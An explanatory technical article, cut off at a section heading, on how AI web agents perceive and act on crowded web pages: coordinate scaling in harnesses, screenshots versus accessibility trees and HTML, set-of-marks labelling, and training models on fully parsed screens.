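# Web agents on visually dense screens: layout understanding, semantic interpretation and how they are tested

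## What a dense screen demands of a web agent

A web agent is an AI model that observes web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and scrolling to complete a user's request, such as booking a train seat or cancelling an order. Most current web agents run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the coordinates of a click. A harness, the software between the model and the browser, prepares the model's input and carries out the actions it returns. Researchers usually treat web agents as one kind of graphical user interface (GUI) agent, alongside agents for phones and desktop programs. Much of what researchers know about crowded screens comes from phones and desktops rather than web pages.

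*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) describes a cycle of perception, reasoning and action in which the agent captures the current state of the page, analyses its content and controls, and selects the action most likely to advance the task. The page then changes and the cycle starts again. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Less is More*. At step t, the agent generates an action aₜ from a goal G, the current screenshot oₜ and a history Hₜ of earlier screenshots and actions. Each action joins the history and affects the next screenshot, so mistakes carry forward. For example, an agent that sets the wrong filter at one step chooses from the wrong list at the next, even if it reads that list correctly.

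### Elements, boxes and page code

An element is one visible item of an interface, such as a button, icon, field, link or table cell. Its bounding box is the rectangle that encloses it, given by the coordinates of its corners. Most tests of clicking check whether the click lands inside this box. If the box runs from x₁ to x₂ across and from y₁ to y₂ down, a click at (x, y) is a hit when x is between x₁ and x₂ and y is between y₁ and y₂, and a miss if it falls even one pixel outside.

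The page code behind the picture is the structured text from which the browser builds the page. An agent can read it as the DOM, which is the browser's tree of page elements, or as the accessibility tree, a simplified version made for screen readers. Both provide labels and roles that a language model can read directly, but *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that some relationships are shown only by where things sit on the screen. For example, the only sign that a caption belongs to a picture may be that it appears underneath. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that page code can be long, noisy or incomplete.

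Grounding means turning a description of an element into its position on the screen. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) describes it as a function that takes a screenshot and an instruction, such as "the search field", and returns the coordinates of a point. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, compare this with how a person who opens a window reads the screen, finds the right control and puts the pointer on it.

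### What makes a screen dense

A dense screen has many elements that are small, close together or alike. For example, an invented order-management page fills a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with a filter panel on the left, an icon toolbar across the top and a table of 40 orders in the remaining space. Each row gives an order number, customer, city, date and status, and ends in three icon buttons: an eye to open the order, a lidded box to archive it and a crossed circle to cancel it. The rows are 24 pixels high, and the icons are 18 pixels square with 6 pixels between them. A user asks the agent to "cancel the most recent unshipped order from Lyon".

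The number of elements on a page depends on what is counted. The table on this page alone holds 320 if every cell and button counts, and 120 if only the buttons do. Published counts vary for the same reason. Chen and colleagues report an average of 56 elements per screenshot in AITW, a dataset of phone screens, and 180 in another, AndroidControl. But *SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 13.83 for AndroidControl, because it counts only interactive elements and uses a single parser for every dataset it compares. For *VenusBench-GD* (2025), which covers web, phone and desktop screens, annotators labelled about 20 elements per screenshot under their own rules. For *UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which covers desktop software, people labelled between 5 and 200 boxes per screenshot, with an average of 71. Because the counting methods differ, comparing that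 71 with the 180 for AndroidControl doesn't show whether desktop programs are more crowded than phone apps.

In the phone data that Chen and colleagues analysed, the region to click covered about 2% of the screenshot on average, but one cancel icon on the order page covers about 0.016%, less than a hundredth of that. Real desktop programs can have elements nearly this small. Nayak and colleagues found that elements in creative software such as Blender and GIMP averaged 418 square pixels, roughly a square 20 pixels on a side, compared with 875 square pixels in entertainment software.

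Spacing needs a separate measure from element count. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand what interface elements do, offers one called normalized interference density. It counts the other elements whose centres fall inside a box centred on the target and three times its width and height. For a cancel icon in the middle of the order table, the count is 5: the archive icon beside it, and the archive and cancel icons in the rows above and below. Adding thirty checkboxes to the filter panel would raise the page's element count but not this one.

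Dense screens also contain elements that look alike. The order page has forty identical crossed circles, which an agent can tell apart only by their rows. On crowded phone screens, Fan and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-VL, before any training on their data, predicted the right type of action in 93% of cases but the right element in only 61%. They attribute the gap to repetitive icons, dense lists and near-duplicate elements. This is plausible, but their comparison did not isolate the effect of similarity.

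The evidence is too mixed to combine these properties into one density score. Nayak and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at locating elements dropped sharply as the number of elements on the screen rose. Creative programs averaged 112 boxes per screen, and entertainment programs averaged 62.8. But the programs with the most elements also tended to have the smallest ones, so we can't tell from this trend whether number or size caused the drop. Research on human vision has a similar problem. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* notes that simple search experiments almost always vary the number of objects and their spacing together, since scattering more objects over a fixed area also pushes them closer together.

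*AutoGUI-v2* found nearly the reverse of the desktop trend. Most models located individual elements more accurately when the target had more neighbours. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy, for example, rose from 64.9% in the sparsest third of cases to 79.2% in the densest. *AutoGUI-v2* suggests that neighbours supply context, so that an icon in a group of related controls is easier to identify than an isolated one. The result may instead reflect target size, because the box used to count neighbours grows with the target, so large targets, which are easier to hit, can also have more neighbours.

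*WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) separates some of these factors by composing artificial desktops from real window screenshots and changing one property at a time. With as many as 12 windows on the screen, the three best models still clicked correctly 70 to 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell below 20% when other windows left only 30 to 50% of the target visible. Web pages rarely stack windows, but pop-ups, cookie banners and sticky headers cover things in much the same way.

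Irrelevant material on the screen can lower an agent's accuracy. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on phone tasks and then gave it only the half of each screenshot that contained the correct click. The share of steps it got right rose from 66.0% to 68.8%, though part of that gain may come from the crop revealing which half of the screen holds the answer.

Vision researchers have several rival measures of clutter. *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* lists the number of objects, the density of edges, the variation in colour and contrast, and whether one image lies on top of another. A definition by Rosenholtz and colleagues, quoted in *Predicting human complexity perception of real-world scenes*, is probably more useful for web agents. They call a display cluttered when excess items, or how they are organised, make someone worse at some task. Density in this sense depends on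 what the user wants to do. The order page is dense for someone who must cancel one order out of forty, but hardly dense for someone who wants to close the filter panel.

### Three abilities on the order page

Suppose the site sorts the table by customer name, and three of the forty orders come from Lyon. The order in row 7 is dated 3 March and marked "Packed", the one in row 18 is dated 12 March and marked "Shipped", and the one in row 31 is dated 9 March and also marked "Packed". The agent should click the crossed circle in row 31, and it needs three abilities to do so.

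Layout tagging means marking where regions and elements lie, what type each one is and how they belong together. On this page the agent has to see that the filter panel, toolbar and table are separate regions, that the table has rows, and that the crossed circle at the right-hand edge belongs to the Lyon order, whose city appears several hundred pixels to its left. An agent that loses track of the row clicks the crossed circle in row 30, 24 pixels too high, and cancels another customer's order.

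Semantic interpretation means working out what an element means, what it does and what state it is in. The agent has to know that a crossed circle means cancel, a lidded box means archive, and an order marked "Packed" has not shipped yet. If it mistakes the archive icon for the cancel icon, it can find row 31 correctly but archive the order instead of cancelling it. The order then disappears from the list as if it had been cancelled, but the warehouse still ships it.

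Practical problem solving means choosing and carrying out the steps that achieve the user's goal. Here the agent must find every Lyon order, exclude the shipped one and compare the dates of the other two before acting. It could scan the table, or filter by city and sort by date. An agent that stops at the first unshipped Lyon order will click the crossed circle in row 7. The click is accurate and the icon is the right one, but the order is six days older than the one the user meant.

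An automatic checker would typically test whether the site ended up with the order in row 31 cancelled and the other 39 unchanged. All three runs fail that check and score zero. Chung, Byun and colleagues object to this kind of scoring on web tasks in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. In one of their examples, the agent must react to a colleague's message with a particular emoji. An agent that finds the right thread but picks the wrong emoji gets the same score as one that never finds the thread.

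The wrong click helps narrow down the cause of a failure but doesn't identify it. An agent that clicks in row 7 may never have compared the dates, or it may have compared them correctly after misreading "9 March" as "2 March". An agent that clicks in row 30 may have chosen row 31 and missed by 24 pixels, or it may have matched "Lyon" to the wrong row. The abilities also depend on one another, since an agent can't compare the dates of orders it hasn't found.

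### Other names and other borders

Published tests rarely use these three names, and they divide the work differently. Nayak and colleagues test element grounding, layout grounding and action prediction. *MMBench-GUI* tests interface comprehension at its first level and grounding at its second. Tang and colleagues split an agent into perception, exploration, planning and interaction, where exploration means gathering knowledge about the software. *AutoGUI-v2* separates where an element is from what it does, which is close to the distinction between layout tagging and semantic interpretation. Jahin and Parvez use much finer categories, seven spatial relations that all fall within layout tagging: left or right, above or below, containment, alignment, nearness, position in a list, and whether something covers the element.

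The differences matter when comparing results. Zhao and colleagues divide an agent's work into planning and grounding. On the order page, their scheme would count both the wrong-row click and the archive click as grounding failures, because in both cases the agent had a sound plan but clicked the wrong thing. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* makes the same distinction, defining a grounding failure as a correct intention attached to an inappropriate element. Chung and colleagues instead separate exploration (reaching the right item) from execution (doing the right thing to it). Their scheme would group the wrong-row click with the click on the older order, because both acted on the wrong item, and would count only the archive click as an execution failure.

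A figure for "grounding errors" should be reported with its definition. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts agents' failures into cognitive failure, misunderstanding of the visual state, grounding error and blindness to hidden operations. For the model GPT-5.4-mini on the web benchmark WebForge, it reports a grounding-error rate of 70.0% and links it to dense layouts with many small click targets. That link is an interpretation of the failures and was not tested by varying page density. On its own, the figure also doesn't separate clicks that missed a correctly chosen icon from accurate clicks on an icon the model had misunderstood.

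## How a page reaches the model as screenshots, code and numbered marks

A harness can send the model a screenshot of the page, the page code, a screenshot with numbers drawn on it, or a mixture. The choice affects what the agent can detect. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button lower on the page, while one that reads page code may already have that button in its input.

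### From the screen to a click and back

The harness first captures the viewport, the part of the page visible in the browser window. The model often receives a smaller copy, because model providers limit image size. For the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A screenshot of the order page has 2.07 million pixels, so it must shrink to about 1,430 by 804. Its 18-pixel icons become about 13 pixels wide, and the 6-pixel gaps between them become 4 or 5.

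Larger screens lose more detail when a harness shrinks their screenshots to a fixed width. If it shrinks a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280, a 24-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide. Enlarging the smaller copy can't restore the lost detail, but an agent can recover it by cropping and zooming into the original.

The model's image encoder then divides the screenshot into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes the convention used by the agent model UI-TARS, which assumes a grid of 28-pixel squares. A screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 46 columns and 26 rows of these squares. An icon measuring 8 by 8 pixels fills about 8% of one square, so the numbers for that square mostly represent whatever surrounds the icon.

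The model outputs its click as text. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model outputs a left click at (512, 742), in pixels. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) trained a screenshot-only agent that gives each coordinate on a scale from 0 to 100, with two decimal places. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, the smallest step on that scale is 0.38 pixels, so rounding hardly shifts the click.

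Finally, the harness converts the model's coordinates into positions on the real screen. If the model saw an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, and the viewport measures W by H, a click at (x, y) belongs at:

X = x × W / w, and Y = y × H / h

The conversion also enlarges the model's errors. On the screenshot shrunk from 3,840 to 1,280 pixels, a 5-pixel error becomes a 15-pixel error on the full-size screen. A 24-pixel icon extends only 12 pixels from its centre, so a click aimed at the centre would miss the icon, whereas a click with the same 5-pixel error on an unshrunk screenshot would still hit it.

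OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends sending screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. Anthropic recommends that the harness shrink them first. The two recommendations don't really conflict, because when a service would shrink the image anyway, shrinking it in the harness provides the final width and height needed to convert clicks correctly. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, an image of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels shrinks to 924 by 1,307, so the harness must multiply each returned coordinate by about 1.16.

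### Correct decisions lost on the way

Han shows how much an agent's performance can suffer when its harness gets this conversion wrong. Han entered WebFovea, a screenshot-based agent, in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, where agents answered questions by operating live websites. Han kept the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in all four submissions and changed only the harness. The score on 100 hidden tasks rose from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100.

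The starter code for the challenge treated the model's coordinates as full-size pixels, but the service had already shrunk each screenshot from 1,920 by 1,080 to about 1,440 by 810. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. None of 1,312 clicks fell to the right of x = 1,440 or below y = 810, which pointed to the scaling error. Han confirmed it with a test image that had six markers at known positions.

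After the fix, clicks landed within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets that they had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. The agent solved 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8, and the share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. The new version included other changes, so the fix may not account for the whole gain. Han credits the fix with most of it because the misplaced clicks had kept the agent looping until it reached the step limit.

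On the order page, this bug would look like a layout error. Suppose the table starts 120 pixels from the top and the cancel icon in row 31 is centred at (1,880, 852). A model that finds the icon in the smaller image outputs (1,410, 639), which is correct for that image. Without conversion, the click lands in row 22, 470 pixels to the left of the icon. In a single run, the agent would seem to have confused two rows. The cause would become clear over many runs, because a scaling bug moves every click towards the top-left corner, and moves it more when the target is farther from that corner.

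Other faults in the harness imitated bad reasoning:

- The model sometimes added stray formatting markers to its replies, and the harness typed them into search boxes. This happened in 15 of 305 runs. Only 7.7% of the affected runs that Han could score succeeded, compared with 41.7% of the clean ones.
- The instructions promised that a line break at the end of typed text would press Enter, but the harness never pressed it. Of 356 typing actions, 79 relied on that promise.
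- The browser drew some dropdown menus outside the page, so they never appeared in the screenshot. In one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.
- The harness reported that a successful click inside an embedded frame had changed nothing, and the model abandoned an action that had worked.

The harness didn't cause every failure. When Han added accurate notes that an action had produced no change, ten stuck tasks stayed unsolved. The model's reasoning mentioned the notes, but it repeated the action anyway. About 7 of the first 10 points gained in the official score came from finishing more tasks before the time limit, and only about 3 came from more accurate answers.

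### What page code keeps and what it leaves out

An agent that reads page code can avoid using coordinates. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same wiki home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. In the tree, a link is a short entry containing a number, the role "link", the name "HomePage" and labels marking it as clickable and visible. The model outputs the number, and the harness uses it to find the element.

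On the order page, the tree might list the crossed circle as a button named "Cancel order", which would make the icon's meaning clear. If the developer never labelled the icon, the tree lists a button with no name. *Region4Web* (2026) notes that its method depends on how completely each page exposes its accessibility information. Pages give weaker clues when their tags don't describe their contents, or when they are drawn on a canvas, an area that a script paints directly.

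Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, built 80 tasks around such differences in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customers. In 40 of them, the answer is only in the pixels:

- The agent counts the rows with a certain background colour, but the accessibility tree doesn't record colour.
- The agent names the contact in a certain visual position after a style rule has rotated the table by 90 degrees, but the tree keeps the original order.
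- The agent reads the third-quarter revenue from a bar chart on a canvas, but the tree contains no chart at all.

In the other 40, the page code has information that the screenshot lacks. One task asks for the name in row 45 of a table when only about 33 rows fit on the screen. Another depends on a priority level stored in a hidden attribute. Levy and colleagues describe these tasks as unsolvable for agents that use only vision. That is too strong for the first task, since an agent can scroll to row 45, but scrolling would not reveal the hidden priority. The paired design could show which input an agent relies on, but the main results cover three agents on the full suite of 375 tasks and don't give separate scores for the two sets.

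Page code can also misrepresent the layout. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) found in *A11y-Compressor* that accessibility trees from a desktop benchmark included hidden elements and listed some visible elements under more than one tag. The trees also put dialogs at the same level as the page behind them. In one case, a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page, and the agent failed with either the tree or a screenshot as input. The tree didn't show that the dialog was on top, and the agent tried to use the controls behind it. With the screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps.

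Page code is also much longer than a screenshot. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform. Its HTML pages contain 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. With GPT-5.1, the average input per step was 56,653 tokens for HTML and 6,720 for the accessibility tree. Adding a screenshot to the tree added only 726 tokens. Token use builds up over a run. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) measured about 241,000 tokens per task for a shopping agent that read each page's accessibility tree.

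### Numbers drawn over the elements

With numbered marks, often called set-of-marks, the harness labels each element in a screenshot with its number from the page code. The model chooses a number, and the harness clicks the matching element. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for web development, uses this method for the agent that checks finished pages. The agent receives a screenshot with a number on every interactive element and a text list of each element's properties. It can also ask for the unmarked screenshot, because the marks may get in the way.

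With numbered marks, the model has to read a label and match it to an element instead of clicking accurately. Dense pages make this harder. The order table has 120 icon buttons, so many of the marks would need three digits. In 12-pixel type, three digits are about 20 pixels wide, which is wider than the icon they label. A mark could hide the difference between a lidded box and a crossed circle, or spill onto the next icon. If the harness finds elements through page code, a control painted on a canvas gets no number, and the model can't choose it even if the control is clearly visible in the screenshot.

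### Reducing what the model has to read

Several systems try to shorten the input. Takeshita and colleagues cleaned accessibility trees with fixed rules that separate dialogs from the background, remove duplicates and group elements into regions. The cleaned trees used about 22% of the original tokens. The model Qwen3-VL-32B completed 20.7% of 358 desktop tasks using the cleaned trees and 15.6% using the ordinary ones. None of the three steps beat the ordinary tree when used alone, so the gain depended on combining them.

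*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) lets the agent choose which parts of a page to read. Its system, PageMem, stores each page as a list of sections, each with a one-sentence summary. A program creates the sections by splitting the DOM into smaller and smaller parts, stopping when a part is short enough or forms a natural group, such as a form, list or table. A model then writes the summaries. During a task, the agent reads the summaries, selects the sections that look relevant and extracts details only from those. If a section is a long table, the agent first goes through the rows in batches and keeps the useful ones. It combines the extracted details into a paragraph and uses that to choose its next action.

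To test how much this process helps, Hwang and colleagues replaced it with a single prompt containing the whole accessibility tree and every available action. On 165 tasks on simulated websites, success fell from 58.8% to 41.2%. It fell most on a content-management site full of forms and filter menus, from 60.0% to 27.3%. The average prompt grew from 1,850 to 8,793 tokens, but the total for all tasks fell from 47.0 million to 36.0 million, because reading by section takes many more calls to the model. The single-prompt version also kept a less detailed record of earlier steps, which may explain part of the lower score.

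Reading by section can also lose information the agent needs. On the order page, the agent would have to keep all three Lyon orders while filtering the rows. If filtering removed row 31 from its batch, the model choosing the action would have no record of that order.

Chen and colleagues, who had raised accuracy slightly by cropping phone screenshots, also tried a method that doesn't require knowing where the answer is. In half of the training examples, they blanked out a random rectangle covering roughly a quarter to a half of the screenshot. At test time, the model received the whole screenshot. This raised the share of correct steps from 69.0% to 71.5% on AITW and from 74.9% to 77.4% on another phone dataset, GUI-Odyssey.

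The evidence from web pages is weaker. On the three test sets of Mind2Web, a web dataset, the gains were 2.0, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points. It is also unclear why masking helps. Chen and colleagues argue that it removes irrelevant elements, but random masks also make the training examples more varied, which can help a model even if irrelevant elements weren't a problem. In their tests, fully random masks worked better than masks that tended to spare the area around the correct click. So if irrelevant elements are the problem, they aren't simply the ones furthest from the correct click.

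### Text first or screenshots first?

Gupta and colleagues argue for using screenshots alone. People use the web through the same visual interface, so they can follow an agent's behaviour more easily. Page code takes many more tokens, differs between sites, can change with small updates, and may be incomplete or misleading when scripts load the content. At each step, MolmoWeb receives the user's instruction, one screenshot, its ten previous actions, and the page's title and address, but not the page code.

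A small model can do well with this input. The 8-billion-parameter version of MolmoWeb completed 78.2% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. An agent using the much larger GPT-4o, with both an accessibility tree and a marked screenshot, completed 65.1%. But the same kind of agent reached 90.6% with GPT-5, so the model mattered at least as much as the input.

Much of MolmoWeb's training data came from an agent that read accessibility trees, with its element numbers converted into screen coordinates. That teacher, which used Gemini 3 Flash, did better than MolmoWeb. It scored 85.6% on WebVoyager, and on the shopping benchmark DeepShop it scored 55.3% to MolmoWeb's 42.3%. Gupta and colleagues note that the teacher is probably a much larger model, and that it doesn't have to aim at pixels or read text from an image. They also saw MolmoWeb fail on small text. The comparison doesn't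 show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Takeshita and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same model the same tasks with different inputs. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 7.0% of the desktop tasks with screenshots and 15.6% with accessibility trees. Of the 44 tasks in the Chrome browser, it completed 2 with screenshots and 8 with trees. Text worked better for this model, but the scores are low, and a model trained to click accurately might do better with screenshots than with trees.

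Even among text inputs, the best choice depends on the model. Enomoto and colleagues compared HTML with accessibility trees on 330 WorkArena tasks. Replacing the tree with HTML raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 52.4% to 67.0% and that of GPT-5.1, with high reasoning effort, from 55.8% to 73.3%. But it lowered the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 46.4% to 27.6%. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b more often referred to elements that didn't exist, probably because it handled the longer input poorly.

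For GPT-5.1, filtering and sorting lists accounted for 15.5 of the 17.5 points gained, which matters for pages like the order table. The HTML included style information about which elements lie on top of others, and clicks that hit a covering element became rarer. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that stronger models used this information, but they didn't test this by removing it.

Adding screenshots to the text doesn't always help. Steiner and colleagues turned screenshots off for their shopping agent because adding them to the accessibility tree had lowered scores in earlier tests on the same shops. On WorkArena, Enomoto and colleagues found that adding screenshots raised scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points for every proprietary model they tried them with. The sites and models differ, so both results may be right. Overall, the evidence favours compact text for weaker models and richer input for stronger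 ones.

### Errors that are already in the input

Sometimes the page code doesn't contain the characters shown on the screen. Han found sites that use custom fonts to hide digits. The code holds rarely used characters, and only the site's own font displays them as numbers. On one site, these characters made up just 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the task asked for. A model reading the code would get that value wrong however well it reasoned.

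The order page could mislead a model in similar ways:

| Input | Possible layout error | Possible meaning error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screenshot | Neighbouring rows and icons run together | The archive and cancel icons look the same, or "9 March" looks like "2 March" |
| Accessibility tree | A dialog covering the table looks like one more item on the page | An unlabelled icon has no name, and a status shown only by colour disappears |
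| Full HTML | Hidden menus appear among the visible controls | The code contains different characters from those on the screen |
| Numbered marks | A number spills onto the neighbouring icon | A number covers the icon that it labels |
| Section summaries | Row 31 is missing from the rows the model compares | A summary leaves out the order's status |

To tell these errors from failures of the model, an evaluator needs the exact image or text that the model received. A logged full-size screenshot isn't enough, because "9 March" may be legible there but not in the smaller copy sent to the model.

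## Tagging regions, elements and their spatial relations

Layout tagging takes a screenshot and lists everything visible on it. For each element or region, the list gives a bounding box, a type such as "button" or "table", any visible text, and a place in a hierarchy of what contains what, such as which row a cancel icon belongs to. For the order page, the list would include all 320 cells and buttons in the table.

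*Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls this task complete screen parsing and describes a screen as a set of N elements. Each element eᵢ = (bᵢ, cᵢ, tᵢ) has a box bᵢ, a class cᵢ from a fixed list and optional text tᵢ. Unlike a grounding model, a parser gets no instruction about where to look, so it has to find every element.

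Programs divided web pages into regions long before vision-language models existed. *VIPS* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2003) split pages from the top down using visual cues, because the HTML can be organised very differently from the layout people see. *VISCA* (2025), which works on automated website testing, still used VIPS as its baseline. It reported that VIPS achieved a best F1 score (explained below) of 48.5% on 45 popular sites that people had segmented by hand.

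### Labels from rendered pages

A model needs many fully labelled screens to learn this task, and labelling them by hand is slow and expensive. Gurbuz and colleagues built ScreenParse, a dataset of 771,458 web screenshots with 21.1 million labelled elements, without anyone drawing the boxes. Their program, Webshot, takes the labels from the page code:

1. It opens each address in a browser window of 1,440 by 900 pixels, turns off animations and captures the top of the page without scrolling. The addresses come from a list of 1 million.
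2. It goes through the DOM and records the box, text, provisional type and parent of each visible element. It converts positions inside embedded frames into positions on the whole page.
3. It removes boxes that are almost entirely outside the window, most boxes smaller than 4 square pixels, and boxes that cover more than half the window, with an exception for images. Where two boxes nearly coincide, it prefers the one for an interactive or meaningful element.
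4. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at the whole screenshot, a crop of the element and a snippet of its code, and chooses one of 55 classes.
5. The same model then looks at the page with all the boxes drawn on it and scores the labelling out of 100. Missing elements count for about 40% of the score, false boxes for 25%, duplicates for 20% and badly fitting boxes for 15%. Webshot discards pages that score below 70.

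Duplicates are common because a single visible button can correspond to several nested DOM elements with almost the same box. A final clean-up keeps the largest box in a group of duplicate containers and the smallest in a group of duplicate buttons or pieces of text.

The last two steps depend heavily on one model, which parses screens poorly when it has to draw the boxes itself. Judging existing boxes is probably easier, and people checked a sample of pages to help set the thresholds. Gurbuz and colleagues still acknowledge that some labels are wrong because of problems such as advertisements, overlays or rendering faults.

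The 55 classes include small controls, such as checkboxes and links, and containers, such as toolbars, side bars and tables. The instructions for step 4 put function before appearance, so an image that acts as a button should be labelled "Button", and text that leads to another page "Link". Choosing a class therefore requires some semantic interpretation. A model that draws a perfect box around the crossed circle but labels it an image has still got the element's function wrong.

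The list of classes also fits the order page badly. It includes tables and list items, but not table rows or cells. The row is the most important group on this page because it connects an order to its buttons. A parser limited to these classes would have to label the row as something else or leave it out. ScreenParse screenshots are also fairly sparse, averaging 27 labelled elements, so the dataset probably contains few pages as crowded as this one.

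### Writing a screen as text

Because a language model produces its output one token at a time, Gurbuz and colleagues write a whole screen as text in a format called ScreenTag. Each element has an opening tag that names its class, four numbers for its left, top, right and bottom edges, its text, any elements inside it, and a closing tag. The numbers run from 0 to 500 on both axes, whatever the size of the screen. Elements appear depth-first, so everything inside an element comes before the next element at the same level. Elements at the same level follow the order of their top-left corners.

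On the order page, the cancel icon in row 31 runs from x = 1,871 to 1,889 and from y = 843 to 861. Each grid step is 3.84 pixels wide and 2.16 high, so the icon's ScreenTag coordinates are 487, 390, 492 and 399. The archive icon beside it ends at 486, so the 6-pixel gap between them becomes a single step. Rounding moves an edge by at most 1.9 pixels horizontally and 1.1 vertically, which is too little to confuse the two icons but reduces the margin for error on an 18-pixel box.

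If the parser has recognised the table row as a group, the depth-first order puts "Lyon" and the cancel icon close together in the text, even though they are several hundred pixels apart on the screen. If it hasn't, an agent reading the text must work out from the coordinates which elements share a row.

To produce ScreenTag, Gurbuz and colleagues trained ScreenVLM, a small vision-language model with 316 million parameters. Normal training gives every token the same weight, so a long paragraph on a page counts for far more than the four numbers that locate it. They changed the training loss to:

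L = −Σ w(yₜ) log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I)

Here, I is the screenshot, yₜ is the correct token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gives it. The weight w is 2 for tags and coordinates and 1 for other tokens, so a mistake about an element's type or position counts twice as much as a mistake in its text.

### When a box counts as correct

The usual way to compare a predicted box with the true one is intersection over union (IoU):

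IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 for boxes that don't overlap and 1 for identical boxes. In many tests, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Suppose a toolbar measures 400 by 50 pixels, and a model draws a box of 500 by 80 pixels that contains all of it. The two boxes share 400 × 50 = 20,000 square pixels and together cover 500 × 80 = 40,000, so the IoU is 0.5, which only just passes. But a click at the centre of the predicted box would still land on the toolbar, wherever the toolbar lies inside that box.

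A given position error lowers IoU much more for small elements than for large ones. If a box of the right size lies 7 pixels to one side of an 18-pixel icon, the IoU is 198 / 450 = 0.44 and the box fails, although a click at the box's centre would still land on the icon. The same error on the toolbar would give an IoU of about 0.97.

To score a whole screen, an evaluator pairs predicted boxes with true boxes, using each box at most once so a model can't get credit twice for the same button. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that have a match, and recall is the share of true boxes that do. If a model draws 100 boxes for the 120 icon buttons in the order table and 90 of them match, its precision is 90 / 100 = 0.90 and its recall is 90 / 120 = 0.75. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 0.82 here. Some tests also require the predicted class to be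 right.

Gurbuz and colleagues mainly report PageIoU, the IoU between the total area covered by the predicted boxes and the total area covered by the true boxes. Because PageIoU doesn't match individual boxes, it can hide serious errors. Suppose a parser draws one box around the three icons in each row instead of a box around each icon. That box is 66 pixels wide, and the icons fill 54 of those pixels, so PageIoU for the buttons is 0.82. But each icon fills only 27% of the box, so no icon has a match and recall is zero. An agent that clicked the centre of the box would hit the middle icon and archive the order.

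### What training on complete screens changed

Gurbuz and colleagues trained existing models on ScreenParse and compared them with the original versions. The table below gives PageIoU on unseen ScreenParse pages and on GroundCUA, a dataset of desktop programs. It also gives recall on the phone screens of ScreenSpot, a test with only a few labelled targets per screen.

| Model | Web pages, PageIoU | Desktop programs, PageIoU | Phone screens, recall |
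|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.228 → 0.585 | 0.030 → 0.090 | 0.143 → 0.108 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.111 → 0.509 | 0.025 → 0.203 | 0.068 → 0.100 |
| OmniParser V2 | 0.270 → 0.503 | 0.361 → 0.398 | 0.489 → 0.552 |

ScreenVLM scored 0.606 on the web pages. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about 25 times as large and had no training on ScreenParse, scored 0.294. Without the extra weight on tags and coordinates, ScreenVLM scored only slightly lower, at 0.592.

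Some of the improvement on web pages may come from learning ScreenParse's labeling conventions, such as which containers get a box and how tightly the box fits. The desktop results are better evidence of a general skill, because GroundCUA uses different labels and covers different software. The gains there are smaller, and most scores remain low. OmniParser V2, a detector that finds boxes without producing language, scored 0.361 on desktop programs before this training, while ScreenVLM scored 0.251 after it.

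Boxes that are too large are a common error on unfamiliar screens. On ScreenSpot's phone screens, ScreenVLM's boxes covered 84.7% of the pixels in the labelled targets, but only 6.6% of the targets had a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. On web pages, the figures were 74.6% and 55.7%. On the phone screens, as with the combined icon boxes in the example above, the model seems to have marked roughly the right area without separating or closely outlining the elements in it. Oversized boxes can give high coverage because even a single box around the whole screen would cover every target completely.

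Identifying element types was harder still. ScreenVLM's score fell from 0.606 to 0.197 when an area counted only if the predicted class was also right. Part of this drop may be due to overlapping classes, such as "Search Field" and "Search Bar", or "Switch" and "Toggles".

In the ScreenSpot test, the models listed everything they could find, and a target counted as found if one of their boxes matched it. Gurbuz and colleagues describe the results as better grounding, but the models didn't have to choose the right box for an instruction. The results therefore support the claim that complete labels teach models to draw better boxes, while the effect on agents' tasks is still to be tested.

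### Coarse structure and precise detail

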